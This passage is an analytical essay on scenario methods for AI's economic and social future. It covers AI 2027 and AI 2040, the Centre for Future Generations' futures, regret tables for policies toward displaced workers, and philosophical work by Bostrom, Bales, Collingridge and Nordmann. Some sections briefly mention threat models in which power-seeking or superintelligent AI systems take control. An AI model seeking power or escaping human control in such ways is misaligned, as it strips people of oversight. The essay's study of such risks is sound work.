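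Claims that these games prepare people for crises can also be tested. Avin and colleagues report that most players wanted to play again, which shows that they enjoyed the game but not that they learned to handle a crisis. A better test would randomly assign officials to either play a two-hour game or read about the same scenario for two hours. A month later, both groups would respond to a different crisis, and judges who did not know who had played would score their decisions. If the readers did as well as the players, governments could save the cost of the games.

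Such a test would still leave out most of the people whose jobs are at stake. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game takes the perspective of powerful actors, though role-plays can be adapted for others. The RAND games about the economy help by including players from business and civil society. For questions about workers' bargaining power, designers could go further and give the roles of laid-off paralegals, union organisers and strikebreakers to people who have done similar work. If the organiser called a strike, the other players would choose whether to walk out, so the facilitator would not have to decide whether it succeeded.

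## Written scenarios and policies tested across many futures

A role-play can end differently each time, but a written scenario sets out one or a few fixed courses of events, and readers can check each step. Written scenarios have different purposes. *AI 2027* is a single detailed forecast. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes five futures without ranking them by likelihood. *AI 2040* is a recommendation to governments. Readers need to know a scenario's purpose to judge it, because a forecast that probably won't come true has failed, while it is only a weak objection to *AI 2040* that governments will probably not follow it.

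### One detailed forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that tries to predict the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, take over the company's programming and then its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027.

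The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started over. Their first ending was a race between the United States and China that goes catastrophically wrong. They later added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that branches off from roughly the same premises. About 25 role-play games and comments from more than 100 people informed the drafts.

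The title *AI 2027* suggests more certainty than its authors had. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted AI models that reason in writing before they answer, American export controls on AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million. It also got many things wrong, as Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge. This is a good record for one forecaster, though we would probably not have heard of a scenario from 2021 that failed.

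### A set of futures without probabilities

*Advanced AI Possible Futures* (Centre for Future Generations, July 2025) describes five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. According to Wolf's *Advanced AI Futures* (2025), the scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and whether a few actors or many control its development.

The Centre for Future Generations used *morphological analysis*, in which an analyst lists the factors that could shape the future, gives each a few possible values, forms every combination, and removes the inconsistent ones. The Centre began with 25 factors and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It then turned each into a yes-or-no question. Two of the questions were whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, and whether at least 20 countries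 or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The staff discarded the ones they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, mostly by looking at pairs and triplets of answers. For example, they ruled out an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments in a world where AI does not speed up AI research, which alone removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines, revised them with 20 outside experts, and ended up with five scenarios, some of which have more than one ending. They decided against giving each scenario a probability.

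Deciding which scenarios to drop takes judgement. The Centre left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says these futures are not unlikely, but it left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers. This makes sense if the aim is to prepare for trouble, but it means that the number of scenarios that go badly is not evidence about the real future.

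For the running question about work, the more important omission is unemployment. The original 25 factors included a rise in American unemployment of at least five percentage points because of AI. The Centre dropped it from the final nine on the grounds that job losses largely follow from how autonomous AI systems are. But two countries with the same AI could lose very different numbers of jobs, depending on their firms, courts and voters. An analyst who cared mainly about employment would have made the speed of adoption one of the nine factors.

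The British government uses a similar technique. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, combines six uncertainties into five narratives. The narratives leave out British government intervention so that officials can add a policy to each one and ask what it would change. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five.

### A recommended future, and working backwards

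The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes what the team thinks should happen. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions by stipulation, while every other country follows its own interests. In the scenario, Washington and Beijing take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move almost all existing chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. In the mid-2030s they hold AI at the level of the best human experts while researchers work out how to make stronger AI safe. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread the transition over a decade or so instead of a single year.

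In the scenario, AI becomes able to take most office jobs, and voters respond with a "citizen's dividend" for everybody, which rises from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. World output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year on average. At the 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it would grow about fivefold in a decade. The dividend would be affordable at either rate if the government could tax the growth. Whether it could and would do so is a political question, which the authors answer mostly by assumption. They hope that voters and politicians will by then have trustworthy AI advisers to show them what each policy would lead to.

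Scenario authors can also use *backcasting*, which starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. RAND and the Long Run Institute have used it in a workshop. In a backcasting exercise, participants first agree on an end state, for example that by 2045 every household can live decently without a wage (the date is invented). They then ask what must be in place just before it, and repeat the question until they reach something that somebody could start now.

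1. By 2040, regular payments must reach everyone.
2. By 2036, the government must collect enough from the owners of machines to fund them, because it can no longer rely on taxing wages.
3. By 2032, tax authorities must be able to trace those profits, including profits that companies book abroad.
4. Since international tax agreements take years to negotiate, talks should begin almost immediately.

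A forecaster who started from today's low unemployment might not think of tax treaties. Backcasting makes them a priority, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to sign one.

The AI Futures Project similarly went back and revised its scenario while planning *AI 2040*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outdo the best programmers, then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the team returned to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop the inspection technology.

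### Why detail persuades

Every step added to a scenario lowers the chance that all of it comes true, as with the details of *The Age of Em*. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance.

Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when steps are added, because each step helps to explain the next. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break in relations after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

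Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) warns that planners who rely on a single scenario are more prone to "anchoring", in which someone's initial estimate of a risk becomes the basis for all later ones. A ministry that has read only *AI 2027*, for example, may start from 2027 and argue about whether to add two years or three.

However, the 11% is the chance of the whole story, and often we only care about the ending. Mass unemployment could follow from a sudden breakthrough, a slow spread of cheap office software, or a recession in which firms lay people off and replace them with AI. If each of these stories has an 11% chance and only one of them can happen, the chance of mass unemployment is at least 33%. Showing that one scenario is improbable therefore doesn't show that its ending is improbable.

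The AI Futures Project knows these objections and still favours detail. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that writers cannot stay vague when they have to say what happens next. For example, governments might plan to retrain office workers because earlier technologies created new jobs for the people they displaced. A scenario writer has to say what those workers retrain for, whether there are enough such jobs, and how soon AI researchers will work out how to automate those too. The paper concludes that retraining is a bad proposal for AGI. It compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A good blueprint doesn't guarantee a good building, but a client should be suspicious of a builder who cannot produce one.

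They also list the drawbacks. A story cannot easily include a sentence such as "with 38% probability, the government nationalises AGI", so readers do not know which steps the writers are sure of. Writers can also become more confident because they have written so much, even if they skipped a difficulty. *AI 2040* may have skipped one. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one of its authors agreed that making AI systems good enough at philosophy could be very hard, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

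If robots take over physical work soon after software takes over office work, retraining fails. But in Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario, where wages recover, someone who retrained as a nurse could benefit for decades. One plausible scenario is enough to show that a policy can fail, but rejecting the policy also requires some view of the other futures.

### How the predictions have fared

People can also check a detailed scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated in February that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the figure was 70% to 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario places 21 months after publication would come after 28 months. On that basis, the team calculated that the leading company would reach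 an "automated coder" in mid-2027, which it defines as AI so useful for programming that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

| *AI 2027* prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI earned at a rate of about $20 billion |
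| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months among the top American companies |
| AI becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027 | About a year early |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| The leading company can keep out organised criminals by mid-2026 | Probably not, by the team's own assessment |

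Outsiders have reached broadly similar conclusions. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a scorecard from April 2026 and the source for the hacking entry in the table, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 as behind. Another 13 were showing early signs of coming true, and it was too early to test the other 9. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the authors' models in 2025 and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

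The single figure for pace is less reliable than it looks. The February estimate was 58% to 66% if the team averaged by category, but 75% or 84% if they averaged over individual predictions, 7 of which out of 15 were about computing power. The authors also chose what to predict and graded their own predictions. And a figure for pace only makes sense if events are following the same course as the scenario. If the Chinese government never merges its AI projects, that prediction was wrong whatever the pace.

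Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted well what AI would be able to do and how much companies would earn from it. In August, they named their prediction about public attention to AI as their biggest error, although they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. Their prediction about the Chinese government had also failed. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the team understands the industry better than it understands publics and governments. Nearly all the predictions tested so far concern capability and early deployment. The record therefore supports taking the team seriously when it says that AI may soon do most office work, but offers little evidence about what would then happen to wages or political power.

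### Objections to AI 2040

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped the team to criticise and improve *AI 2040*, published a fundamental objection to its form, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Ngo calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and complains that readers cannot tell which steps the authors want and which they included because they seemed realistic. For example, people in the story hand a great deal of power to AI systems in 2040. Ngo would prefer a slower handover. According to Mowshowitz, the authors would too, so a reader who took the date as a recommendation would misunderstand them.

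Mowshowitz replies that a story has to follow one path, and that telling no stories would be worse. Larsen points critics to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. Ngo also advised the team to remove the dates. Mowshowitz disagrees, because critics would then have complained about vagueness. The defence of dates is convincing, since without them nobody could check whether the inspectors are ready before the treaty requires them. The defence of mixing hope and realism is weaker, because the authors could have labelled each step as hopeful or realistic in the main text, where more people would see it.

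Other critics question whether the plan is politically feasible. One reader of the project's announcement asked why a government frightened by AI wouldn't take over the companies, since it has the legal powers to do so and voters might approve. Others doubt that China would sign a deal that kept it permanently behind, or that America would sign one that let China catch up. Mowshowitz grants that terms acceptable to both would be hard to find, but notes that many treaties looked impossible before they were signed. Critics who don't expect superintelligence soon reject the plan's premise, and Mowshowitz agrees that they should oppose it.

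The authors do not expect governments to follow Plan A either. Timewell's *AI 2040 Forecast Explained* reports that they give it a 3% to 15% chance, and Plan D 25% to 50%. Alexander presents Plan A as a "floor", a standard for judging other proposals. If a politician promises retraining or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be better than Plan A.

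A plan with a 10% chance of success can still be the best one to try, but only if failing halfway would not do too much harm. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's essay, a member of the project estimated that the deal between America and China had about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening before 2040. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a collapse could be quite bad. Both countries would have shared their research and built far more computing power than they had in 2030, so the race could resume at a faster pace. To judge the recommendation, we would need to know how it performs in futures where governments make mistakes, but in the main story one of the governments makes none.

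### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

*Scenario Planning for AI X-Risk*, an essay on strategies against catastrophic AI risks, describes methods that judge each strategy across several plausible futures. The most systematic is *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They designed it for *deep uncertainty*, in which experts cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities. Analysts start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then choosing the best policy for it.

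1. They build a computer model that takes a policy and a set of assumptions and calculates the outcome.
2. They run it thousands of times with different assumptions. Ten uncertain factors with three possible values each already give 59,049 combinations.
3. They look for what the failures have in common, such as slow hiring combined with low tax revenue.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run the model again.

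The book's main example was how to combine economic growth with environmental protection over the 21st century. Fixed plans did badly in some futures. A plan that set near-term targets and relaxed them if they proved too expensive did better.

Unemployment benefits are an example simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose benefits last six months and count as failing if more than half of the workers who lost their jobs are still unemployed when the payments end. If a share *f* of the unemployed find a job each month, the share still unemployed after six months is (1 − *f*)⁶, which is more than half whenever *f* is below about 11%. Benefits that last two years fail only when *f* is below about 3%.

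We worked this out without predicting *f*. Six months would be enough for the paralegals in the earlier example, but even two years would be too short for the dispatchers. Officials who disagree about the future of AI can now debate the narrower question of whether the monthly rate might fall below 11%, and they can track the rate as it changes.

The method still depends on what the model includes. If analysts leave out elections, they won't discover that voters would abolish the policy, however many times they run the model.

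### Three policies in three futures

Analysts often compare policies by their *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. Suppose a government can afford one of three policies for displaced workers: retraining grants, unemployment benefits that last two years, or a basic income. In the "slow" future, AI spreads over decades and people find new jobs. In the "dip" future, wages fall sharply and recover after about ten years. In the "collapse" future, machines can do almost everything within five years. The scores below are invented. They rate how well displaced households do, from 0 to 100, after allowing for the policy's cost.

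| Score | Slow | Dip | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Two-year benefits | 75 | 65 | 45 |
| Basic income | 50 | 70 | 80 |

The best scores are 90, 70 and 80. Subtracting each policy's score from the best one in the same column gives its regret.

| Regret | Slow | Dip | Collapse | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants | 0 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Two-year benefits | 15 | 5 | 35 | 35 |
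| Basic income | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Of the three policies, the two-year benefits have the smallest maximum regret, so a government that wants to avoid serious mistakes might choose them even though they are not the best policy in any of the futures.

Someone who trusts probability estimates would instead choose the policy with the highest average score. If the slow future has a 70% chance, the dip 20% and the collapse 10%, that policy is retraining, which averages 74, against 70 for the benefits and 57 for the basic income. If all three futures are equally likely, it is the basic income, which averages about 67, against 62 for the benefits and 50 for retraining. The benefits come a fairly close second both times, so two officials with opposite views about AI could both accept them, which is much of the practical appeal of a robust policy.

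Comparing policies only by their largest regret gives an extreme future as much weight as a likely one. Forecasts can help correct this. If we ignore the dip, the basic income has a higher average score than the benefits only when a collapse is more than about 42% likely. Many officials would be willing to say whether the chance is above 42%, even though few could say whether it is 10% or 20%.

The next step is to repair the policy. Two-year benefits do worst in a collapse, because the benefits run out and there are no jobs to return to. The government could pass a law in advance that converts the benefits into a basic income if the share of adults with jobs falls by five percentage points within two years. Suppose this version scores 73, 66 and 70. Its regrets are 17, 4 and 10, so its largest regret is 17, half the original policy's.

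The law's early date matters because workers would do better to win the promise while they still have bargaining power. The trigger is a weak point, since an ordinary recession might set it off or a later government might change how it counts jobs.

### Who chooses the futures

In RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would be very serious. For AI, the review recommends concentrating on futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, especially those for which nobody has prepared.

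Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide beforehand what evidence would make them reconsider. If AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far away. They think labour policy can respond to observed market effects, such as job losses. That works if change is gradual, but in a collapse, a government that starts drafting a law when job losses appear may be years too late. This is a reason to combine their advice with a law passed in advance that takes effect when a trigger is met.

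Planners must still choose which futures to include, and that choice can determine which policy ranks first. If the officials in the example decide that slow change is too comfortable to be worth planning for, they delete the first column. The basic income then has no regret in either remaining future and clearly ranks first, although nobody has learned anything new about AI or basic incomes. A planner who follows the advice to concentrate on demanding futures could do this without noticing.

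Adding a future to the table can matter as much as deleting one. Suppose the machines' owners move their profits abroad and the government cannot tax them. None of the three policies would then have enough funding, and the government might wish it had bought shares in the AI companies while it could afford them. The table does not show this because it has no column for that future. Running a computer model thousands of times does not solve the problem, since the programmer decides which factors can vary and by how much.

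It helps to publish the discarded futures and the reasons for discarding them. The Centre for Future Generations did this in enough detail for outsiders to dispute its choices. Planners could also let people with different interests add futures that worry them. A union might add one in which employers use the threat of automation to cut pay long before machines can do the work, and a tax office might add the one with the missing profits.

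## What philosophers and ethicists add

Anyone who compares retraining grants with a basic income has to decide what it means for a household to do well. An official who counts only money will rank the policies differently from one who also counts having a job. A computer model can't settle this, because its users have to specify which outcomes are better. Philosophers work on such questions using thought experiments and arguments that list each premise separately. Some also practise *ethical foresight*, the study of moral problems a technology may raise before it is in wide use.

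### What a job provides besides money

In a thought experiment, a philosopher describes an imaginary situation, changes one feature while holding everything else fixed, and asks whether our judgement changes. If it does, that feature matters to us. The procedure resembles a controlled experiment, except that the result is a judgement instead of a measurement.

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates, so that nobody needs human labour any more. Everyone in this world is unemployed but has material abundance, so whatever still seems wrong with it must have a cause other than poverty.

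The same technique can separate the things a worker loses along with a job. A philosopher can start with a 52-year-old paralegal who looks after an elderly father and whose job AI has taken over, then change one detail at a time.

| Version | Does the paralegal have a good income? | Do other people have jobs? | Can the paralegal still do anything useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
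| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |

Version 2 restores the lost income, but the neighbours still go to work and people at parties ask what the paralegal does. If the paralegal's life still seems worse than before the layoff, the job provided more than money. In version 3 nobody has a job, so there is no shame in not having one. A reader who finds this version easier to live with than version 2 cares about status. The paralegal can still nurse their father or mend a neighbour's fence, but in version 4 machines do these things better too. If that seems like a further loss, the job and the chores also provided a purpose.

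Most people who lose a job today lose both pay and status, and often a sense of purpose, so it is hard to tell from surveys which loss hurts most. The distinction matters for policy because a basic income moves people from version 1 to version 2 but doesn't give them status or purpose. Even version 3 would not end competition for status, since, as the blogger Smith points out, only so many people can go to Oxford or Harvard.

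According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom calls the problem in a world without jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it relatively superficial. People would need a culture that educates them for leisure, including art, sport, games and conversation, and Bostrom describes historical precedents for one. The problem in version 4 is "deep redundancy". Exercise is pointless if tiny robots can train your muscles while you sleep, and so is studying if an AI can write new knowledge into your brain. Older utopias mostly don't raise this problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they still have scarcity and illness but handle them better.

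Bostrom considers several remedies for deep redundancy, and each can serve as another version of the thought experiment. An AI could set the paralegal demanding challenges, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". Or, in an example that Arena Magazine mentions, a friend could ask for something that only the paralegal can give. Suppose the paralegal's father wants only his own child to read to him, so a machine with a better voice can't take over. If reading to the father makes version 4 acceptable but the artificial challenge doesn't, then the paralegal missed being needed more than being good at something.

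The economists Korinek and Suh found that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for humans. Such a job provides income and probably status, but it may not provide purpose. A judge might feel needed if people want a human to hear their case, but a clerk might feel ridiculous copying forms that a machine could copy faster.

The method requires holding everything else fixed, which nobody can really do. Arena Magazine objects that any humans who lived to see such a world would change, so a future in which unaltered people rule a "solved" universe is a fantasy. We also judge version 4 as readers who grew up expecting to work, and one reader's judgement may not be typical. Researchers could at least check how common a judgement is by showing each version to a different random group, as in the experiments on self-driving cars.

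Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't work out how to weigh different goods against one another. According to a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, so life in version 4 would lack an essential ingredient of meaning. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any missing meaning. But we cannot say whether version 4 is better than the world we have without knowing how much pleasure it takes to make up for a given loss of meaning. The exercise is more useful to planners as a guide to what to measure. For example, a survey of people who have lost their jobs to AI should ask about income, status and purpose separately.

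### A catastrophe in three premises

Philosophers use thought experiments to test judgements of value. They can also list the premises of a claim about cause and effect, so that a critic has to say which one is wrong. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) does this for the worry that many ordinary harms from AI could combine into a disaster. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that make one another worse.

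Bales starts from a world much like ours. No single government or company dominates it, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit, as the imaginary machine does when it conquers the world to make more paperclips. At least at the start, these assumptions exclude the best-known AI disaster scenario, in which a superintelligent system suddenly takes over. AI still becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, armies and research. The argument then has three premises.

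1. *Harms.* AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the concentration of wealth.
2. *Interaction.* Together, these harms are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. *Catastrophe.* The combined harm is large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

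The first premise is hard to refute because it doesn't require every listed harm to occur. An economist who expects wages to recover can reject lasting unemployment and still accept the other harms. Bales openly sets aside AI's benefits, including the possibility that it helps defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers, because the aim is to describe how things could go badly wrong. A critic could object to this omission.

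To support the second premise, Bales argues that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can produce a group of ambitious people who see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it, with support from those who have lost out. The resulting unrest weakens the state. Responding to attacks and accidents also takes money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities notice less of the damage and have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

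For example, a government might be able to pay benefits to ten million laid-off workers, and it might be able to repair a payment system within a month of a cyberattack. But if the attack comes while those workers depend on the payments, many of them cannot pay their rent that month, and false stories about who stole the money could set off riots.

Such effects can also reinforce themselves. Suppose a harm of 10 units weakens society's response, which leads to a further harm of 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20. If each round is 90% as large as the one before, the total approaches 100, and if the rounds do not shrink, it grows without limit. Bales is most concerned about loops that fade slowly or not at all. A policy that reduced each round from 90% to 50% of the previous one would prevent four fifths of the total harm, even though the original harm would still occur.

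But interactions can also reduce harm. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI might make governments more capable. Bales leaves these effects aside, which is reasonable when describing a threat, but determining whether the interactions are harmful on balance would require estimating the effects in both directions.

The third premise is the weakest, because a very bad period is not necessarily a permanent one. Bales suggests three ways the damage could last. A few people might gain extreme power and keep it with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Institutions might hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refused would lose to their competitors, until nobody could take the decisions back. Or power-seeking AI systems might take control more easily in a society that was already failing.

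The first possibility, a lasting dictatorship, needs a strong state, but the second premise relies on states becoming weaker. Bales answers that a weakened state could fall to a coup, and the new rulers could then use AI to strengthen it. That is possible, but it adds another event that the argument depends on.

Bales gives no probabilities and claims only that the threat is plausible enough to deserve further study, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. Readers can add their own probabilities. Someone who gives the first premise a 90% chance, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 5% if both are true should give the whole argument about 2%. If another reader agrees on the first two but gives the third 30%, the result is about 14%. These two readers know they disagree about whether societies recover from disasters, and can look for evidence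 on that instead of arguing about AI in general.

A reader who rejects the third premise may still have to change plans because of the first two. The comparison of retraining, two-year benefits and a basic income assumed that the government could deliver whichever policy it chose. If mass unemployment weakens the state, the benefits could fail when most people need them. AI could then reduce workers' political power both because employers would need them less and because the governments they elect could do less for them.

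### Steering before the facts are in

Rahwan and colleagues based their case for experiments on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, including his remedies. Collingridge wanted decisions to be *corrigible*, or easy to correct. He thought societies should keep several options open and avoid relying on a single technology. For example, many small units of production leave more room to change course than a few huge ones.

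Suppose law firms let AI draft all their documents, lay off their paralegals and stop training new ones. If they discover a serious flaw after two years, they can rehire the people they laid off. After fifteen years, many of those people will have retired, and the rest will have forgotten much of the work. A firm that trains a few paralegals every year pays for staff it doesn't strictly need, but it can still stop relying on AI. It can justify the expense without forecasting AI's failures, as long as it recognizes that there may be some.

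Another response to the dilemma is ethical foresight, which tries to learn about the consequences sooner. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), the philosopher Philip Brey recommends looking for moral problems at three levels. For AI agents that do office work, the three levels could look like this.

| Level | Example | Possible moral problem |
|---|---|---|
| The technology in general | Agents that act without direct supervision | Nobody knows who is responsible for a mistake |
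| A product built with it | An agent that handles insurance claims | It collects customers' medical details |
| A use of the product | An insurer lets it reject claims automatically | People who are too ill to appeal lose money |

The ethicist consults engineers and existing studies of the future to learn which products and uses are plausible, then checks each against a list of values such as autonomy, privacy, justice and well-being. The ethicist then evaluates how serious and likely each problem is, and what to do when values conflict. Problems with the technology in general are the safest to predict because they don't depend on what people later build, but many of the worst harms come from particular uses, which are much harder to foresee.

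The checklist also makes the method systematic, so an ethicist who works through it is less likely to overlook privacy when most of the discussion is about jobs. But it consists of values that people hold now, and the technology may change those values.

### Judging the future by standards that may change

The contraceptive pill is a standard example. An ethicist in 1955 with a perfect forecast of the pill's effects on behaviour would have known that many more people would have sex outside marriage. Most people around the ethicist would have considered this a serious harm. Many people today would judge the same forecast differently, because they value women's freedom to decide when to have children and care less about chastity. The ethicist could have predicted every fact correctly and still given advice that later generations rejected.

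Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, describe three levels of the change in sexual morality that followed the contraceptive pill. At the level of general values, sexual and reproductive autonomy and privacy replaced chastity and fidelity in public discussion. Principles also changed, such as a right to contraception, as did people's judgements in particular cases, such as whether to approve of an unmarried friend who takes the pill. Other things also influenced sexual morality in those decades, so nobody can say exactly how much of the change the pill caused.

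Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink developed the theory of *technomoral change* partly to write better scenarios. The theory describes how technology changes moral standards. They argue that people mostly follow moral routines without thinking about them. When a new technology disturbs a routine, people start to argue about it, and the argument may lead to a new routine. A technomoral scenario goes through these stages repeatedly, so its characters' morals change along with their technology.

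1. In 2026, people expect healthy adults to earn a living, and many look down on those who don't.
2. By 2032, AI has taken most office jobs. Half the people on a typical street are out of work through no fault of their own, so the old expectation no longer makes sense to them.
3. People argue. Some say that money without work ruins a person's character. Others reply that pensioners seem to manage, and that nobody has a duty to do what a machine can do.
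4. By 2045, people have stopped asking one another what they do for a living. In an alternative ending, the few remaining jobs carry enormous prestige, and people without one feel more ashamed than ever.

An ordinary scenario would probably have kept the attitudes of 2026. The technomoral version is harder to write because the author has to predict how an argument ends, and both endings here are plausible.

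Nickel and colleagues think the theory doesn't explain why some changes cause an uproar and others don't. People can change their routines without an uproar, as when they move from the country to the city. They can also be deeply unsettled by a technology nobody has used yet, such as a chip for choosing a child's characteristics. Groups can settle on different standards, as happened with privacy after the introduction of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in computer.

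Some philosophers and ethicists suggest that the important factor is *moral uncertainty*, in which people no longer know which values apply or what a familiar word means. The meaning of "dead" became uncertain once machines could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, and the meaning of "unemployed" could become uncertain too. If survey respondents could not say whether someone living on a basic income was unemployed, retired or neither, that might be an early sign of a coming public dispute over attitudes to work.

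Weighing values differently can also reverse a policy recommendation. Suppose one policy leads to a busy society in 2050 and another to a leisured one, with equal incomes. In the busy society, most adults have jobs, and it scores 80 out of 100 for giving people a role and 30 for free time. The leisured society scores 20 and 90. Someone who puts 70% of the weight on having a role and 30% on free time prefers the busy society by 65 to 41. Someone who puts 20% on having a role and 80% on free time prefers the leisured one by 76 to 40. Both agree about the facts, but the ranking changes when the weight on having a role falls below 50%.

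Later generations might approve of whichever policy a government chose, because each society would probably teach its members to value what it offers. Children in the leisured society would grow up with little respect for jobs, and those in the busy one would wonder how anyone could live without a job. We therefore cannot decide which policy is better by asking whether the people of 2050 would approve of it.

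An analyst can at least calculate the result with both sets of weights and say whether the recommendation changes. It also makes sense to ask how people came to approve of their situation. If citizens of an automated country say they don't mind having no political influence, their approval counts for less if they have never had such influence and know of no alternative. Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions also helps. A government that expands free time but keeps training people for work lets the next generation choose differently, whatever it turns out to value.

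### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

In 2007, many ethicists were discussing how nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a tiny scale, might improve people's brains or let them live forever. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) argued that much of this work should stop. A typical statement begins with "if" and a barely conceivable technology, and continues with "then" and a consequence that supposedly needs attention now. People forget along the way that the technology is hypothetical.

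Nordmann gives the example of research on ageing. If we could abolish ageing, we might have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some advocates go from this hypothetical to the claim that anyone who questions the research today is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

1. Speculative ethicists make remote possibilities seem like facts that are on their way.
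2. Ethical attention is scarce, so attention to an incredible future comes at the expense of present problems.
3. We cannot properly judge a life that technology has transformed, because we have no standpoint outside our own.

Nordmann concludes that ethicists should ask why we should accept a particular promise about the future, rather than what the future will bring. He also wants them to ask whether the promised technology would solve a problem people actually have.

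The first premise is well supported, at least for the debate Nordmann was criticising. According to the minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people made sure that the trend was real or highly plausible before looking for ways to stop it.

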